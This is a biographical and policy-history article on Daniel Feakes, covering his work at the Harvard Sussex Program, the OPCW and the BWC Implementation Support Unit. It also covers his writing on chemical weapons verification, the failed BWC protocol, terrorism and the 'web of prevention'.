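# Daniel Feakes: Chemical and Biological Weapons Research at Sussex, Policy Work at the OPCW, and the Biological Weapons Convention's Support Unit

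## Who is Daniel Feakes, and how did he get from Sussex to the United Nations?

Daniel Feakes is a specialist in the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. He began as a researcher at the University of Sussex in 1996 and joined the staff of the international chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague in 2009. In November 2014 he became chief of the Implementation Support Unit (ISU), a small United Nations office in Geneva that serves the member states of the Biological Weapons Convention. *Informations recentes* (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 2015) lists a BA in history and German and an MA in contemporary European studies, both from Sussex.

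### The two treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and has been in force since 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological and toxin weapons. The International Plant Protection Convention's *Biological Weapons Convention* describes it as the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban an entire category of weapons. In his slides *Understanding Biological Weapons and an Introduction to the BWC*, Feakes describes a biological weapon as a system that spreads disease-causing organisms or toxins to harm or kill people, animals or plants. It generally has two parts, the agent and a means of delivering it.

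Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which entered into force on 29 April 1997, any toxic chemical or precursor counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion. For example, a waterworks can legally hold a tank of chlorine, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if its owner intends to gas people with it.

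The treaties differ most in how anyone checks that states obey them. The CWC created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose staff form the Technical Secretariat. States declare their weapons and relevant chemical plants, and the Secretariat sends inspectors. In *The CWC Review Conference*, a 2002 publication of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), the political scientist Alexander Kelle counted four states that had declared chemical weapons stocks, at 33 locations, and eleven that had declared past or current production facilities.

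The BWC has no inspectors and no organisation of its own. From 1995 to 2001, its states parties, the countries legally bound by it, negotiated a protocol to add a verification system, but they never finished it. In *The Emerging European Disarmament and Non-Proliferation Agenda on Chemical and Biological Weapons*, Feakes (2002) described how the European Union lobbied China, Iran, Russia and the United States in the last months of the talks, as rumours of American opposition circulated.

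Five years later, the states parties agreed on something much smaller. At their 2006 Review Conference, one of the roughly five-yearly meetings at which they assess the treaty, they set up the ISU to give them administrative and practical support, and they renewed it in 2011. At the unit's launch, Sergei Ordzhonikidze, the head of the UN's Geneva office, called its creation "a milestone in the history of the Convention" (*Opening Remarks by Director-General of UNOG*). In December 2014, Russia's delegation called the ISU a "modest result" beside the institutions of the other treaties on weapons of mass destruction, according to Richard Guthrie's daily reports in *The 2014 Meeting of States Parties* (2014), written for the BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP), a civil society group. Russia was arguing for new treaty negotiations at the time and had good reason to play the unit down, but it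 was plainly right about the unit's size.

### The Harvard Sussex Program

Feakes learned about chemical and biological weapons policy at the Harvard Sussex Program (HSP), a joint research programme of the two universities. Its founders were Julian Perry Robinson, of Sussex's Science Policy Research Unit (SPRU), and Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard. Meselson had been involved in the subject since the summer of 1963, which he spent at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, according to Harvard University's *Meselson CBW Archive*. The University of Sussex, in *Countering the Spread of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, dates the programme to 1990, but the author's note to Feakes's 2002 article gives 1991 and adds that Robinson and Meselson had by then been collaborating for 25 years.

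The programme's stated mission was to apply scholarship to public policy in order to strengthen the constraints on developing and using these weapons. In practice, much of the work was collecting material. HSP kept a large open archive at Sussex and a database of some 15,000 events since 1987, and from 1993 to 2011 it edited a bulletin on the two conventions that specialists used as a journal of record. The University of Sussex calls HSP the leading centre worldwide for research in its field, but it made that claim in a submission to a national assessment that rewards universities for showing influence outside academia, which is a reason to discount it somewhat.

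The "yellow rain" affair better illustrates what the founders had in mind. In 1981 the US government accused Soviet-backed Laotian and Vietnamese forces of attacking Hmong villagers with toxins. HSP independently checked the evidence and found that it did not hold up. Its research attributed the yellow material to honeybee droppings. Washington never withdrew the charge, but most other governments and experts came to accept the honeybee explanation.

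Feakes's first job there was junior. According to his curriculum vitae, which Meselson (1997) enclosed with a letter to the OPCW, he worked at HSP in 1996 and 1997, building a database to archive official documents and doing research support for the bulletin. He had just finished a 20,000-word master's dissertation on how Western Europe's defence industry was becoming European and global, so he was already familiar with international security when he began working on chemical weapons, a new subject for him.

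### A guest at the OPCW, 1997 to 2000

In June 1997, about five weeks after the CWC entered into force, Meselson met José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, in The Hague and discussed how HSP might help the new Secretariat. HSP already had a researcher in the city, Treasa Dunworth. On 19 July Meselson wrote to Bustani that Feakes would take over from Dunworth and arrive on or about 4 August. Feakes would work mainly in The Hague and spend some time at Sussex, and the OPCW could assign him tasks.

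Feakes worked in the OPCW's External Relations Division, but HSP employed him. The surviving letters show this, because every extension of his stay needed an exchange between the programme and the Director-General. Bustani (1998) wrote that he was "most pleased" to hear Feakes would stay until the end of January 1999. As that date approached, HSP was still waiting for a foundation grant, so Meselson and Perry Robinson (1999) told Bustani that they would employ Feakes month by month until the money arrived. They asked the OPCW to let him keep his building access and computer passwords in the meantime.

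Feakes worked in the OPCW's building for most of its first three years, but he was not one of its officials. His publications about the organisation soon afterwards therefore came from someone who had seen its early work at close range and was free to criticise it.

In 2000 he went back to Sussex as a research fellow at SPRU, still with HSP, and stayed until 2009. He wrote most of his work on the two treaties during these years. He and his colleague Caitríona McLeish wrote a resource guide for the CWC's Second Review Conference in 2008, and that November he gave evidence to the British parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee.

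Official accounts differ on how long Feakes worked at HSP. The International Federation of Biosafety Associations, in *Daniel Feakes*, says he was a research fellow there for 12 years before he joined the OPCW in 2009, and the UN gave the same figure when it appointed him. The University of Sussex lists him only for 2000 to 2009. His placement in The Hague very probably explains the difference. The 12-year count starts in 1997, when he moved to the Netherlands, while Sussex was listing the members of its own half of the programme and seems to have counted from his return. The author's note in UNIDIR's journal supports this, placing him in The Hague for HSP from 1997 until 2000 and at SPRU afterwards. Neither count includes the junior year of 1996–97, perhaps because he was not yet a research fellow. Including that year, he spent somewhat more than 12 years at HSP.

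### On the OPCW's staff, 2009 to 2014

In 2009 Feakes returned to The Hague, this time as an OPCW official. He was a Senior Policy Officer in the Verification Division until 2013 and then Strategy and Policy Adviser in the Technical Secretariat. His official biographies give the title of the verification post but don't describe what he did in it. They give more detail about his work on the Third Review Conference of the CWC and the OPCW's education and outreach programme.

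The Third Review Conference took place in The Hague from 8 to 19 April 2013. Preparations had started on 7 June 2012, when an open-ended working group, which any member state could join, first met under Nassima Baghli of Algeria, as the OPCW reported in *Preparations begin for 3rd Review Conference* (2012). Ahmet Üzümcü, by then Director-General of the OPCW, told the conference that the Secretariat had given the working group details of its work over the previous five years, both in presentations and in a document. The Secretariat then updated this information in a background note for the conference, which also covered the next five years.

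The UN credits Feakes with a part in the "preparation and conduct" of the conference. This fits a policy officer's work, but the OPCW issued its papers in the name of the Secretariat or the Director-General, so no particular passage or proposal can safely be attributed to him. He changed posts at some point in 2013, so he may have worked on the conference in either post or both. The OPCW also named him as one of the three members of the editorial group of its magazine, *OPCW Today*.

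His role in education and outreach is much better documented. His biography in the OPCW conference booklet *Education for Peace* (2014) describes him as responsible for both within the organisation. From 2012 he was also secretary to a temporary working group on the subject, which reported to the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. Djafer Benachour, an Algerian professor of industrial chemistry, chaired the group, which met four times in The Hague between April 2012 and September 2014. Its members ran projects between meetings.

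The OPCW took an interest in school chemistry because its first task, overseeing the destruction of declared chemical weapons, was nearly finished. By September 2014 it had 190 member states, and 86 per cent of declared chemical weapons had been destroyed. The year before, it had won the Nobel Peace Prize and taken on the removal of Syria's chemical arsenal. Üzümcü argued that success would in future depend on "weapons not re-built". Inspection alone could not ensure this, because inspectors cannot supervise every chemist who might one day help to make new weapons.

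The working group based its final report, OPCW's *Education and Engagement* (2014), on this argument. The OPCW had done some outreach since an "Ethics Project" in 2001, mostly to tell chemists and students that the treaty existed and what it prohibited. The group wanted education to count as part of preventing the return of chemical weapons, and so as part of how each country carries out the CWC. It recommended a standing expert advisory group to continue the work, and advised teachers to start with the many uses of chemicals, most of them beneficial, and then introduce weapons. The Scientific Advisory Board adopted the report on 25 November 2014. Feakes was the group's secretary and may well have drafted much of the text, but the recommendations are those of Benachour's group and not necessarily his own views.

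The most visible product of the work was a conference at OPCW headquarters on 22 and 23 September 2014, the organisation's first on education. About 120 people from more than 40 countries attended. At the opening, Üzümcü launched web-based teaching materials, including videos, a lesson plan and a workbook for secondary-school chemistry students. Feakes spoke about the OPCW's approach to education and outreach, and later summed up a session on how universities, international organisations and training institutes could work together. The working group held its last meeting over the following two days. Feakes left for Geneva within about two months.

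### The move to Geneva

Feakes was the fourth person to run the ISU in 2014. Its head, Richard Lennane, left on 1 March, and Piers Millett, a political affairs officer, stood in for him. On 15 May Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, chief of the UN's regional disarmament branch, took over while the UN looked for a permanent head. Millett left at the end of June. Member states had to agree to fund Kraatz-Wadsack's temporary appointment. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, in *News from 2014* (2014), records that the chairman of that year's BWC meetings wrote to them in April and gave them until 2 May to respond, with silence counting as agreement. In early 2015 the unit was still advertising for two more political affairs officers.

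Feakes became chief of the ISU in late 2014, not about 2016 as people sometimes say. The same UN news page carries the announcement that he would succeed Lennane, at grade P-5, a senior level of the UN's professional staff. The item is undated, but it sits between one on briefings of 7 and 11 November 2014 and one on a letter of 19 November, which places it in the middle of that month. It described him as still working at the OPCW. On 1 December, the opening day of the annual meeting of BWC states parties, Guthrie's report for the BWPP introduced him as the new head of the ISU and "formerly" of the OPCW. The International Federation of Biosafety Associations also says he left The Hague in November 2014. The exact day he took over is uncertain by a week or two.

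The later date probably comes from the BWC's Eighth Review Conference in November 2016, where Feakes served as Secretary-General. He had been chief for about two years by then. He already signs himself as chief in his introductory slides, which feature Ambassador Mazlan Muhammad of Malaysia, who chaired the BWC's meetings in 2015. A contact entry that the IPPC registered in February 2019 lists him in the same post.

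## What did he argue about checking and strengthening the treaties?

In December 2002, twelve years before he took over the BWC's support unit, Feakes published "Evaluating the CWC verification system" in *Disarmament Forum*, UNIDIR's journal. In it, he assessed in detail how well governments were checking compliance with the CWC. He wrote it as advice to the treaty's First Review Conference, which met a few months later, and nearly every part ends with a recommendation.

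Feakes thought most people judged the CWC by what its inspectors did and paid too little attention to what governments did. The inspectors could check only a small part of what the treaty forbids. Governments had to check the rest at home, and many were not equipped to do it.

### Two levels of checking

The OPCW relies first on states' declarations and on routine inspections to confirm them. If a state party still suspects another of cheating, it can request a challenge inspection of any site in that country, declared or not.

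The declarations and routine visits depend mainly on the treaty's three annexed lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers warfare agents and close relatives with few peaceful uses, while Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals that industry uses more widely. States also declare "other chemical production facilities", which are plants that make certain unlisted organic chemicals.

The national level consists of laws, data collection and a National Authority, the office in each country that deals with the OPCW. The treaty contains little about any of them. Feakes attributed this to the negotiators' reluctance to tell governments what to do inside their own borders.

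He based his case for the national level on the general purpose criterion, which extends the ban to millions of unlisted chemicals. In a 2001 workshop paper, which he quotes in the article, he and Julian Perry Robinson estimated that the OPCW's staff monitor "only a small fraction" of what states have promised. Only a government can find out whether someone on its territory is turning an unlisted chemical into a weapon, and the treaty obliges it to make sure nobody does.

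A country whose law punishes only work with listed chemicals can fill in its OPCW declarations perfectly and still have no means of detecting or prosecuting a group that makes a weapon from something else. Feakes warned that such countries could become "safe havens", since terrorists have no reason to keep to the schedules. The criterion also covers chemicals not yet discovered. In the same issue of the journal, Jean Pascal Zanders of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) pointed to existing gaps in the schedules. They left out the salts of some listed chemicals, and there were reports of new warfare agents, developed in secret, that the negotiators had never considered.

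Feakes considered having the OPCW's staff police unlisted chemicals too, but doubted it would work. Some states parties wanted to confine the treaty to the chemicals listed in its schedules, and neither governments nor chemical companies would welcome the extra scrutiny. Intelligence agencies already did much of the relevant monitoring and did not like to share what they found. The inspectors' sampling equipment could detect only listed chemicals.

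The figures he collected showed poor national performance. By the end of 2001, only 111 of 145 states parties had given the OPCW details of their National Authority, and more than half of the members had not told it what laws they had passed. During 2000 the Secretariat sent 241 requests to 88 states to clear up points in their declarations, and by April 2001 it had answers to 46 per cent of them. It also searched open sources for chemical plants that states should perhaps have declared, and by March 2002 it had found signs of them in at least 44 countries. Five of those countries then sent new declarations, three sent incomplete ones, three promised to declare later and three replied that they had nothing to declare, which accounts for 14 of the 44.

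Feakes concluded that national monitoring "could prove to be the verification system's weakest link". He was right to say only "could", because his figures mostly measure paperwork, and a ministry that ignores a letter from the OPCW is usually short of staff rather than hiding chemical weapons. He also described no case in which a weak national law had let someone build a weapon. But his figures do show that many governments could not have known whether anyone was breaking the treaty on their territory, which is enough to support his conclusion.

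### Which plants should inspectors visit?

Feakes also thought the OPCW was sending its inspectors to the wrong places. In 2001 about 85 per cent of its verification spending went on chemical weapons facilities, mostly because states parties wanted inspectors present while the weapons were destroyed, even though instruments could have done part of the monitoring.

Industry inspections got what was left. The OPCW had capped them at 132 a year since 2000, although 26 states had joined the treaty since 1999 and almost 4,000 more plants had become open to inspection in 2000. It was also short of money, so in 2001 it carried out only 57 per cent of the 132, or about 75 inspections. Even if inspectors had visited only the newly eligible plants, they would have reached about 2 per cent of them. The OPCW expected to carry out 60 per cent of the 132 inspections in 2002.

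He accepted that destroying old stockpiles mattered, but those weapons were under guard and their number was falling. He expected the longer-term danger to come from states or groups that misused new chemistry. So he wanted smaller teams and more monitoring equipment at the destruction plants, and more inspections of industry. He adopted a target from VERTIC, a London group that studies verification, of a 75 to 25 ratio between weapons-related and industry inspections by 2006, with further improvement afterwards. He proposed it to correct the imbalance in spending, but didn't say whether the ratio should be measured in money or visits.

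Another question was which industrial plants to visit. Inspectors had found that almost no Schedule 1 facility could switch to making weapons in quantity, that most Schedule 2 plants had little potential for misuse, and that none of the Schedule 3 plants they had seen could make Schedule 1 chemicals. Some of the "other" plants could make these chemicals. They are often modern factories that can change quickly from one product to another. Inspectors had visited only a tiny fraction of the "other" plants, and up to 500 more might have the same capability.

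The OPCW's staff wanted to act on this. Their May 2002 draft of the 2003 budget gave 93 of the 132 industry inspections to other chemical plants and 39 to plants handling listed chemicals. The states parties settled on 60 for the other plants and 72 for those handling listed chemicals, still a big change from 32 and 100 in the 2002 budget. Feakes welcomed the trend and wanted it to go further, partly because each inspection of the other plants confirms that the treaty covers more than the chemicals listed in its schedules.

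At the annual conference of states parties in October 2002, India's representative objected to shifting resources towards these plants, calling it "not merely a major policy shift but a reinterpretation of the Convention". Other states similarly argued that inspectors should concentrate on Schedules 1 and 2, because the schedules rank chemicals by the risk they pose. The European Union took the opposite view at the same meeting and wanted inspections to be based on what a plant was capable of making.

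India's objection looks weak legally. The treaty opened these plants to inspection, and the states parties were free to divide up the visits when they adopted each budget. The objection is stronger as a complaint about the original bargain, since the negotiators had put the listed chemicals first and the change would move much of the burden onto ordinary chemical companies. Feakes could answer that the inspectors' own findings pointed to the other plants, although his figure of 500 was a projection from a small sample. Alexander Kelle, writing in the same issue, was less sure that redirecting routine inspections would be enough to put the general purpose criterion into practice as science changed.

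The OPCW has since moved much closer to what Feakes wanted. The OPCW (2025) reported 229 inspections in 2024, 200 of them in industry. The table compares that year's industry inspections with the figures Feakes gave.

| Industry inspections | Plants handling listed chemicals | Other chemical plants | Share at other plants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2002 budget | 100 | 32 | 24% |
| Staff draft for 2003 | 39 | 93 | 70% |
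| 2003 budget as adopted | 72 | 60 | 45% |
| Carried out in 2024 | 63 | 137 | 69% |

So by 2024 the split within industry was almost exactly the one the staff had unsuccessfully proposed in 2002. The balance between weapons and industry has changed even more. Weapons-related work, including special missions to places such as Syria, took 37 per cent of inspectors' working days in 2024. The end of the destruction programme probably contributed more to this change than policy did. The United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in July 2023.

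In *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), the Indian delegation urged a return to 241 industry inspections a year, the number before the COVID-19 pandemic. This is compatible with India's 2002 position, which was about how to share out inspections rather than how many to carry out. In its November 2025 budget decision, the OPCW (2025) approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. The 2027 figure may have changed since, because the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents* includes an Executive Council decision of 7 October 2026 on a draft 2027 budget.

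### The inspection nobody asks for

Challenge inspections mattered to Feakes because they connect the two levels. Unlike routine visits, they can cover any suspected breach, including one that involves an unlisted chemical. They could help a government that had lost control of part of its territory, expose one that was cheating, or let an innocent state clear its name.

By 2002 nobody had requested a challenge inspection. Feakes expected the problem to get worse, since each year without a request would make the first one a more hostile act. He criticised the United States in particular for repeatedly accusing Iran in public of running a secret chemical weapons programme while using none of the treaty's procedures to settle the matter. He argued that if Washington was worried enough to say so openly, it should have taken every available step to find out. He proposed that the OPCW hold at least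 one realistic practice inspection a year, each in a different region.

His prediction has held up so far. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no state had requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and July 2025, or used the treaty's separate procedure for investigating an alleged chemical attack. Feakes did not foresee that states would find another way to send inspectors. Over the previous decade the OPCW had run special missions in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Germany, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, on mandates improvised for each case. These missions have partly served the same purpose as the treaty's procedures, mostly after someone had used or threatened to use a toxic chemical. They are less obviously a substitute when one state only suspects that another has a hidden factory.

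The OPCW still trains for challenge inspections. In May 2025, 13 inspectors practised complex scenarios with live agents in Slovakia. But 51 states parties had not yet told the OPCW where an inspection team could enter their country, even though the treaty requires it. Feakes had complained about this kind of neglect by national governments.

### The European Union as a negotiator

In the July–August 2002 issue of *Disarmament Diplomacy*, Feakes asked whether the European Union could do more for both treaties by acting as a bloc. Foreign ministry officials from the fifteen member states met in Brussels in two working groups, one on arms control and one on non-proliferation, each for about a day a month. They drafted common positions, which ministers usually approved without further debate.

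He found no agreement on whether this helped. Critics called it a "policy straitjacket", because a member could propose only what the other fourteen would accept. Supporters called the EU a "laboratory of consensus". In their view, a proposal accepted by fifteen governments had already faced many of the objections it would meet in a full conference. Feakes took the first phrase from Rebecca Johnson and the second from Camille Grand, who had both been writing about nuclear weapons.

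Feakes used the BWC's Fifth Review Conference, in November and December 2001, as a test case. Belgium, which held the EU's rotating presidency, asked the other members not to make national statements and wanted to speak for all fifteen afterwards. That arrangement broke down fairly quickly, and the members divided the subjects among themselves. Some of those involved thought that making a single statement had weakened Europe's voice and that good proposals had never been presented to the conference. Others thought the coordination had been "perfect". Feakes reported both opinions without taking a side, but the rest of the article makes sense only if he thought coordination was worthwhile.

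Feakes was more definite about why the EU had become active. He thought the main cause was the United States, which was pulling out of international negotiations and seemed to be losing interest in treaties altogether. The EU's new initiative on weapons of mass destruction was officially a response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but he thought it had little to do with terrorism.

The initiative produced a four-page list of 42 proposals, which EU ministers adopted on 15 April 2002. They ranged from vague aims, such as working for a successful end to the BWC Review Conference, to specific steps, such as turning the BWC's confidence-building measures, the yearly reports that states exchange on laboratories and outbreaks, into usable databases. Feakes called the list a "quantum leap" from a policy that had consisted largely of declarations, but he was sceptical about the old methods it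 retained. The EU already appealed to every country outside the CWC at least once a year, with meagre results. Ten EU members had supplied 68 per cent of the OPCW's fund of almost €1 million for helping victims of a chemical attack, but only seven had offered staff or equipment.

What the list lacked, he argued, was any link to the EU's work outside diplomacy. The European Commission was building up civil protection, disease control and expert teams that would be just as useful after a biological attack. He wanted heads of government to adopt a "Common Strategy" that joined all of this together. The instrument existed, but the EU had used it only for its relations with Russia, Ukraine and the Mediterranean, and had drawn criticism each time. His other recommendations were more modest:

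- The EU should pay into the OPCW's assistance fund and propose a similar one for the BWC.
- A separate fund should help developing countries send delegates to treaty meetings.
- The EU should finance practice inspections under the CWC and perhaps host trial visits under the BWC.

EU leaders adopted a strategy against the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction in December 2003, and the EU later paid for work on the BWC. The strategy was wider than the one Feakes had proposed, since it also covered nuclear weapons and missiles. There is little reason to credit his article for the strategy, because the EU had been moving toward one since 2001.

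### Why the BWC talks failed

Feakes had less reason for optimism about the BWC, because the attempt to give it a verification system had just collapsed. A special conference in 1994 had set up the Ad Hoc Group, a negotiating body open to all states parties, to draft a protocol. By the end of 2000, EU member states had submitted 14 joint working papers and almost 90 separate ones.

The United States rejected the draft in the summer of 2001. Whitby and Dando (2001), in *The biomedical community and the biological and toxin weapons convention*, noted that it was the only negotiating state to do so, after six and a half years of talks. Washington argued that the measures would not stop the spread of biological weapons. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, wrote that other governments had known of American doubts, but few had expected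 Washington to reject the whole negotiating format as well as the text.

Governments then lowered their aims. On 13 November, the British minister Ben Bradshaw said in a parliamentary answer that Britain now hoped for an agreed final document from the Review Conference, which was to open six days later (Hansard, 2001). The conference could not produce one. Zanders and colleagues describe how the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate in the final hours. On 7 December the delegates adjourned for eleven months, for which Pearson and Sims (2002) held the Americans responsible.

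Feakes and Jez Littlewood, another specialist on the treaty, wrote about the failure in *Hope and ambition turn to dismay and neglect*, a 2002 article for the journal *Medicine, Conflict and Survival*. They concluded that the conference failed "principally, but not entirely" because the United States would not let the Ad Hoc Group continue. This judgement concerns the events of December, not the rejection of the draft in the summer. They also pointed out that accusations of cheating under the BWC were not new. They thought the treaty needed strengthening as much as ever, but could not tell whether governments had the will to do it.

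"Not entirely" seems fair, because the talks were in difficulty before the United States ended them. Zanders and colleagues observed that in the first half of 2001 it was already becoming clear that the protocol would not be ready in time for the conference. Still, a group can finish a late draft the following year if it keeps its mandate.

In his EU article, written between the two halves of the conference, Feakes asked European governments to press for some kind of follow-up mechanism when it resumed and to keep supporting a legally binding agreement. States parties did agree on a follow-up, which was to meet every year on set topics. The topics, listed at the time by the Acronym Institute, included the security of dangerous microbes, the response to suspicious outbreaks and, in the final year, the responsibilities of scientists. Feakes later returned to the subject with Graham Pearson,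 in an article on the outcomes of the Sixth Review Conference for UNIDIR's *Toward a Stronger BTWC*. States parties never reached a binding agreement, and Dando and Whitby (2025), looking back on the talks more than two decades later, still thought rapid progress unlikely.

### The book on the OPCW's creation

Feakes's largest project at Sussex was a history of how the CWC got the kind of organisation that the BWC lacks. *The Creation of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (Kenyon and Feakes, 2007) covers the treaty's negotiation, the commission that prepared for its entry into force and the first ten years of operation. It explains how officials used the treaty to set up a body that could send inspectors to army depots and chemical factories, and it draws lessons for other treaty organisations. The publisher calls it the first comprehensive study of the OPCW.

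The publisher lists Feakes and Kenyon as authors, but the University of Sussex's catalogue describes the 319-page volume as co-edited. It lists Feakes as the author of chapter 9, a co-author of chapter 2 and a contributor of sections to chapters 1, 3 and 6. It also describes him as the main researcher on the project behind the book and says he was responsible for the book's overall coherence. It would therefore be wrong to quote a passage from the other chapters as his own view without checking who wrote it.

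Both editors had unusually good first-hand knowledge of the OPCW's early years. Ian Kenyon had run the preparatory commission as its Executive Secretary from 1993 to 1997, and Feakes had arrived on his HSP placement just as the OPCW was starting work. But Kenyon was also helping to write the history of his own commission.

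## What role did he see for scientists, campaigners and other non-state groups?

Between 2003 and 2008 Feakes published four works about people outside government. Some of these people help to uphold the bans on chemical and biological weapons, and a few want the weapons for themselves. He already knew Pugwash well. This international movement of scientists works on disarmament, and in September 1997 it held a workshop with HSP in Geneva on strengthening the BWC. Feakes (1997) reported in *Geneva meeting on Strengthening the BWC* that 47 people from 20 countries, including India, Pakistan, Iran and Israel, attended by invitation.

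### Why was there no mass movement?

In *Global civil society and biological and chemical weapons*, Feakes (2003) asked why these weapons had never drawn protests as large as those of the early 1980s, when hundreds of thousands of people marched against nuclear missiles in European cities. He concluded that the use of science and technology in governing chemical and biological weapons had taken the place of "global civil society", meaning the campaigns, charities and professional bodies that act across borders independently of governments.

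The history of Pugwash fits his answer. It held a conference on chemical and biological weapons in 1959, and ran study groups on biological weapons from 1964 to 1969 and on chemical weapons from 1974 to 1992. These were small groups of specialists who hoped to persuade governments rather than organise mass protests. HSP worked similarly when it checked the evidence on yellow rain.

His explanation works less well for the years before the Second World War. According to *How Did the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom Campaign...*, a history of the league's early work, many people protested after Germany first used gas, in Belgium in 1915. The league later tried to turn fear of gas into support for general disarmament. The league did not stop the arms race, but the threat of gas could clearly mobilise people who expected to be its victims.

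The later absence of a mass movement also has simpler explanations. Nuclear war could have destroyed whole countries, and the missiles stood at bases where people could protest. Biological weapons were already illegal under a treaty by 1975, so campaigners against them had no obvious demand. To show that experts took the place of a mass movement, one would need some reason to think one would otherwise have formed. It is easier to accept the weaker claim that the outsiders who mattered in this field were mostly experts. *The role of civil society...*, a chapter on chemical weapons by Crowley, McLeish and Revill, describes work of this kind, such as monitoring the use of chemicals as weapons and uncovering what governments were doing.

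### Using treaties between states against terrorists

Feakes wrote about terrorists in *The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention*, a chapter in Bellany's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2007). He must have finished it between December 2006 and March 2007, because he reports a meeting of health ministers on 7 December and describes an Interpol workshop as planned for March.

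The people who negotiated the two treaties were thinking about Cold War armies and quantities of gas large enough to change a battle, but a terrorist needs far less. Feakes still thought rewriting the treaties would be a mistake. Each was a package of compromises between competing national interests, and reopening one part could undo the rest. He preferred that governments carry out the duties they had already accepted.

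The most useful of these duties concerns criminal law. Treaties bind states rather than individuals, and Feakes had already warned in 2002 that weak national laws could create safe havens for terrorists. Under the CWC, each member must ban people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids the state to do, back this ban with criminal penalties, and apply it to its citizens abroad. The BWC is vaguer and requires "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the making or keeping of biological weapons. Once such laws exist, police can arrest someone for acquiring a weapon without waiting for an attack.

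In April 2004 the UN Security Council extended this approach in Resolution 1540. The resolution requires every UN member, including those that haven't joined the treaties, to make it illegal for non-state groups to have these weapons.

Destroying army stockpiles under the CWC also leaves less for anyone to steal. A member state can ask the OPCW for help after a chemical attack, whoever carried it out. The OPCW practised for this in Croatia in September 2002, with an imaginary attack on an airport terminal. But politics limited how far the organisation could go. José Bustani had pushed for a larger role against terrorism after September 2001, and the United States used this against him in its successful campaign to remove him as Director-General.

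The legal route was slow, by Feakes's own figures. In October 2003, when the OPCW's members adopted a plan to speed up national legislation, 33 per cent of them had comprehensive laws. By 2005, the year of the plan's deadline, only 40 per cent did. A 2003 survey found that just 31 BWC members had laws to carry out that treaty.

Laws also need someone to enforce them. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground in March 1995, operated in a rich country with a large police force, but, as Bellany notes, the authorities had given it remarkably little attention.

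Feakes was sceptical about the size of the threat. The Tokyo attack killed 12 people, and others often put the casualties at more than 5,000, but he pointed out that the World Health Organization counted 54 people with severe injuries and about 980 with mild or moderate ones. Most of the rest had psychological symptoms and were understandably afraid. He complained that American concern had grown since the 1990s with little assessment of the danger. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, which killed five people, US spending on civilian biodefence rose from $414 million in 2001 to $7.6 billion in 2005.

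He expected a single attack to change little, but he thought it would be much worse if some groups came to use these weapons routinely. He valued the two treaties partly because they maintain the taboo against using them.

Bellany read the chapter as expressing doubt that either treaty could effectively cover terrorism, while the University of Sussex, in its summary, stresses the contribution they can make. Both readings are fair, because Feakes opposed formally extending the treaties but wanted governments to make better use of what they contained.

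### The web of prevention

In October 2007 Feakes, Brian Rappert of the University of Exeter and Caitríona McLeish introduced *A Web of Prevention*, a book on how to govern research in the life sciences. Their *Introduction* (Feakes, Rappert and McLeish, 2007) links the phrase "web of prevention" to the International Committee of the Red Cross, which launched an appeal about biotechnology and weapons in 2002. The idea is that no single measure can stop people from using biology as a weapon, so governments, companies and scientists need many partial measures that support one another. The Red Cross compared this to fire prevention, for which a town needs fire doors and smoke alarms as well as a fire brigade.

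An earlier version of the idea was more military. In 1993 Graham Pearson, then head of Britain's chemical and biological defence laboratory at Porton Down, called for a "web of deterrence" made up of verifiable treaties, export controls, protection against attack and a determined response to anyone who acquired or used the weapons. Strategists had already used the same phrase about NATO's nuclear forces. By the late 1990s Pearson was calling for a "web of reassurance" instead, and had added controls on how laboratories handle, store and transfer dangerous microbes.

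Scientists belong in the web because much of the knowledge and equipment needed to make a biological weapon is dual-use, meaning it also serves peaceful purposes such as making vaccines, farming and basic research. A fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. In 2002 the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinate their export controls, lowered the size at which it controls fermenters from 100 litres to 20 because it was worried about terrorists. But no government can ban fermenters, so the people who use, sell and pay for such equipment have to help prevent its misuse, even if they have never thought of their work as a security matter.

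The book concentrates on measures that affect research, and several of its chapters are doubtful about them:

- Codes of conduct can set agreed standards and make scientists think about the ethics of their work.
- Laws can protect whistleblowers, but Brian Martin argues in the book that official channels rarely give the protection people expect, and that whistleblowers need better skills and contacts.
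- Universities can teach researchers about misuse, but someone has to decide who needs to know what, and highly trained scientists may prefer to govern themselves.
- National or international bodies can review risky experiments.
- Scientists can advise the BWC's members on new developments.
- Governments can control exports of microbes and equipment.

In her own chapter, McLeish found three different models of dual use in current policy and asked whether they might exclude some of the people who could help.

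The introduction, "A Web of Prevention?", opens with a disagreement between Martin Rees, president of the Royal Society, and Ross Anderson, a professor of security engineering at Cambridge. In June 2006 Rees warned in the *Guardian* that even one person would be able to cause widespread disruption "through error or terror". He wanted scientists to forgo risky or unethical experiments. Anderson called the controls Rees had in mind "foolish and wicked". He argued that the diseases that kill millions occur naturally, and that if Western universities refuse to train Sudanese pathologists, Sudan will lack the health service that might catch the next epidemic.

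Feakes and colleagues do not say which of them was right, but they accept that controls on publishing research can quickly lead to censorship and excessive secrecy. They also admit that the book has too little about initiatives outside the West. This is a serious gap, because Anderson's objection is about what controls would do to countries like Sudan.

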